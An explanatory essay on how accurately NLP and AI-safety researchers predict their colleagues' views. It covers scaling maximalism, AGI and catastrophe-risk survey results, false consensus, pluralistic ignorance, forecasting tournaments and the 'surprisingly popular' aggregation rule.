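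Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people privately reject a view or custom but wrongly think that most others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993) that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Students could see others drinking but not their private doubts. NLP researchers could mislead each other in a similar way if they work on large models because the field rewards it but doubt that scaling will be enough.

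The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with oneself. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named it in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In one experiment, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought most other students would make the same choice they did.

The published averages show that false consensus wasn't the main cause of the scaling gap. Even if the 17% who agreed with scaling maximalism all gave the highest possible prediction, counted as 90%, the 83% who disagreed must have predicted about 38% on average for the overall average to be 47%. That is more than twice the true figure, whereas false consensus would have made them underestimate support for the view. This calculation leaves out people who took no side or skipped the prediction.

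The same reasoning shows that respondents who agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmarks underestimated how many others shared their view. Even if everyone who disagreed had given the lowest possible prediction, those who agreed would have predicted no more than about 73%, but 88% agreed.

People who rejected scaling maximalism overestimated its support, which resembles pluralistic ignorance but doesn't establish it. An average prediction of 38% or more doesn't mean these people thought most of their colleagues disagreed with them, and uncertainty would also raise their predictions. The survey also didn't measure whether people kept their doubts to themselves, which is central to pluralistic ignorance.

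The philosophers' results don't settle the matter either. Participants underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points on average and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4, which looks like the reverse of false consensus. Compression could produce this pattern even if no one felt isolated, because it makes people underestimate support for popular views, which are by definition the ones most participants hold.

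Individual answers would help separate these explanations. If false consensus contributed to the gaps, people who agreed with a statement would predict more support for it than people who disagreed. If uncertainty caused the compression, the compression should be strongest among people with little confidence in their predictions. If Twitter distorted researchers' view of the field, the 76% who followed or posted about NLP there should have overestimated support for scaling more than the 21% who didn't.

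The survey collected all the answers needed for these comparisons, but Michael and colleagues promised to publish only aggregate statistics to protect respondents' privacy. Their consent form allows them to share de-identified data with other researchers, who could make the comparisons with their cooperation.

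## What do the gaps mean for claims about what experts think of AI risk?

Four of the metasurvey's 32 statements were about AGI and the largest effects AI might have on the world. On three of them, the average prediction was within two percentage points of the result.

| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 |
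| Recent large-scale modeling is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| This century, automation through AI could plausibly change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | −16 |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 |

As a group, respondents accurately predicted how many of their peers considered an AI catastrophe plausible. They clearly underestimated agreement only on societal change, and that gap was typical for this survey. Respondents predicted 57% agreement with the societal change statement and the actual figure was 73%. The line fitted to all 32 statements also gives a prediction of 57% at that level of agreement. For the catastrophe statement, the line gives 41%, so the actual prediction of 37% was more accurate than usual.

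### What "plausible" leaves open

Michael and colleagues concede that some people may read "plausible" as "possible" and others as "likely". A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers* thought that some would take it to mean a chance of at least 1%, and others only that the event wasn't impossible. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could therefore agree with the statement while someone who put it at 10% disagreed. The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a catastrophe or the share who expected one.

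Other answers suggest that many people used "plausible" in its weaker sense. Of all respondents, 23% said both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would have a positive impact in the future. They may have considered a catastrophe unlikely or thought the potential benefits outweighed the risk. A catastrophe seemed plausible to 32% of those who expected a positive impact and 60% of those who didn't.

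Respondents also imagined different events. Some dismissed the idea that AI could cause a nuclear war because they thought nobody would ever give it control of the weapons. Others thought that if countries were already close to war, a mistake by an AI system supplying one minor warning signal could start one. A few objected to the word "decisions" because people choose how to train AI systems and where to use them.

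Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues conclude that the 36% who agreed understates how many people were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is reasonable for harm in general, but the figure could also overstate serious concern about catastrophe, because it includes people who meant only that they couldn't rule one out. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and members of underrepresented groups (53%).

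The statement that AGI should be a priority for the field is also easy to misquote. It mentions benefits as well as risks, so the 58% who agreed may include people who were mainly enthusiastic. And 23% of all respondents disagreed with the statement even though they thought AI could plausibly transform society.

### How well other groups predicted themselves

One reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, apparently from outside the field, wrote that they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. This is a single anecdote, but NLP researchers themselves did not, on average, make the same mistake.

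People who work on AI risk have also misjudged their own communities. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It also surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares their opinions with their predictions of what their community thinks.

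Participants first rated how far they agreed with a statement on a five-point scale, and later used the same scale to rate whether "the community as a whole" believed it. This is cruder than asking what percentage of the community agrees. Someone who knows that 40% of the community holds a view can't express that figure on an agreement scale. The method can show that people are wrong about the direction of opinion, but it measures the size of their error poorly.

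In 2024, most of the alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their community did. They also predicted that their colleagues would see safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, but opinion leaned fairly strongly the other way. Two respondents complained that the questions on this subject were unclear.

Alignment researchers were much better at predicting which research their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected evaluations, which test what models can do, and interpretability, which studies how models work internally, to be the most popular, and theoretical work the least. Perhaps research priorities are easier to judge because they show up in papers, jobs and grants, while expectations about the future often don't. AE Studio didn't test this idea, which also doesn't explain why NLP researchers' average predictions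 about AGI were so accurate.

Effective altruists overestimated their community's enthusiasm for work on AI risk. They gave AI risk and existential risk in general (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) an average rating of 3.84 out of 5 for how promising they were, but their average prediction was 4.43. They expected these to be the community's top causes, but others, including global health and animal welfare, ranked higher. About 25% agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, while the prediction was that more than 40% would.

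AE Studio points out that funding for these causes matched the predictions better than it matched people's opinions. It suggests that effective altruists may have mistaken the priorities of major funders such as Open Philanthropy for those of the community. If so, their mistake resembles that of NLP researchers, who may have misjudged their own field's opinions because of prominent voices on social media.

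AE Studio recruited almost all participants through posts on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest them, expected the people who finished it to be more junior and less involved than the term "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year. That is good evidence that most were working researchers, but respondents may still have differed from colleagues who never saw the survey or gave up on it. As in the NLP survey, such a difference could make accurate predictions about the field look wrong.

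Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, also predicted each other's views. They included experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why such predictions might be useful. Nobody can check a forecast about the distant future for decades, but forecasters can find out within days how well they predicted another team's answer. They propose reciprocal scoring, in which organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams and each team predicts the median of the other's forecasts. Karger and his coauthors describe success at this as an imperfect substitute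 for accuracy about the world.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This looks like the false consensus effect, which was not the main cause of the NLP survey's gap on scaling.

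According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. That doesn't show that the lower probabilities were correct. If people guess others' views partly from their own, those with typical views will predict the group well even when the group is wrong. The group was also unusual, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

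It is easy to confuse a prediction of what people think with a prediction of what will happen. Someone who expects 30% of experts to choose a scenario may think the scenario itself is much more or less likely than 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute later began a three-year panel survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. A commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* wrote that the institute had revised its report because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' answers.

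These results suggest that an expert's statement about what "most researchers think" is weaker evidence than a survey of those researchers. The NLP survey's accurate prediction about catastrophe was the average of hundreds of guesses, but a journalist who quotes one researcher gets only one guess. Individual predictions were off by at least 18.5 points on average, whereas the margin of error for a random sample of 327 people is at most about 5.5 points. Surveys also have problems with who chooses to answer, but an expert who generalizes from the colleagues they know has a similar problem.

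### Direct surveys answer different questions

Two recent surveys of AI researchers could easily supply opposite headlines. Only 3% named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI, according to O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* But Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

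O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI-related papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question about people's greatest worry and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. The most common worry was malicious use, at about 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, which many people would group with existential risk.

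O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention long-term, speculative risks receive. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put existential risk first, but a question about people's greatest worry can't measure how many take a risk seriously. Only 7% named jobs, and that doesn't mean the other 93% weren't worried about unemployment.

Field asked a much less demanding question, since a researcher whose main worry is misinformation can easily agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophes. The 78% in Field's survey could include all of the 3% in the other survey, along with many people whose greatest worry was something else.

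Field's other results show that someone who agrees with that statement may be committing to very little. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are generally overstated. These answers are compatible, since someone may think a risk deserves professional attention but less alarm than it gets.

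The sample was small, with 111 responses to 1,090 invitations. Most of the people Field invited had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but he also contacted about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and people from an AI safety fellowship. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, who agreed with the statement more strongly than others did but were too few to account for the 78%.

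Field notes that a much larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, asked about probability, and roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities presumes researchers have special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. But it can distinguish a researcher who puts the risk at 1% from one who puts it at 20%, which a question about plausibility can't do.

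### Whether surprising opinions are more likely to be right

Researchers can also combine opinions and predictions to look for the correct answer to a question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted. They designed this "surprisingly popular" rule for factual questions that most people get wrong but a well-informed minority can answer correctly.

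One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people out of 100 say yes and 40 say no. The rule works as follows:

1. Everyone answers the question and predicts what share of the group will say yes.
2. The 60 people who say yes expect most others to agree, so they predict 80% on average. The 40 who say no know that Philadelphia is a common mistake, so they predict 70%.
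3. The average prediction is 76% yes (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70), and therefore 24% no.
4. In fact 40% said no, which is 16 points more than predicted. The rule selects "no", although a majority vote would have selected "yes".

The method works here because the people who know the answer also know that others get it wrong, while those who get it wrong don't know of a better answer. Both groups expect "yes" to be popular, so more people answer "no" than predicted.

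For scaling maximalism, the rule selects "disagree", because 83% of respondents disagreed and the prediction was only 53%. For revolutionary societal change, it selects "agree", because 73% agreed and the prediction was 57%. For catastrophe, it selects "disagree", but 64% disagreed and the prediction was 63%, and a one-point difference is too small to be a useful signal.

On scaling and societal change, the rule selects the same answer as a majority vote, so it doesn't point to a knowledgeable minority that was outvoted. The rule would often agree with the majority in this survey even if nobody had special knowledge. Uncertainty can pull predictions toward 50%, which makes the majority's answer more popular than predicted, and the rule selects whichever answer is more popular than predicted.

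In the published figures, the rule picks the minority view on only three of the 32 statements: that most research on open-ended language generation is on the wrong track, that the same is true of most research on interpreting black-box models, and that governments should regulate NLP systems, which 41% believed. In each case, agreement was only 4 to 7 percentage points higher than predicted. The rule was also meant for factual questions, and whether governments should regulate something is not a factual question.

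The evidence that surprisingly popular answers tend to be right is weaker for forecasts than for known facts. Michael and colleagues describe the results for forecasts as positive but more mixed, citing a test on American football games by Michael Lee, Irina Danileiko and Julie Vi (2018) and a study of crowdsourced predictions by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2020). Football games are also decided within hours, whereas the survey's statements on societal change and catastrophe cover the rest of the century. Michael and colleagues say they can't treat the surprisingly popular answers in their survey as a sign of what is true, though they think it is worth asking why some answers were more popular than expected.

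Respondents' mistake about the popularity of scaling maximalism doesn't show whether the view was false. That depends partly on how much later progress came from new techniques, which the leading models were already using by 2023. But such progress wouldn't be enough to refute the view. Some techniques only achieve the same result with less computing power, and the survey's statement allowed for all the computing power and data that could exist this century. The older methods might eventually have reached the same capabilities with much more computing power.
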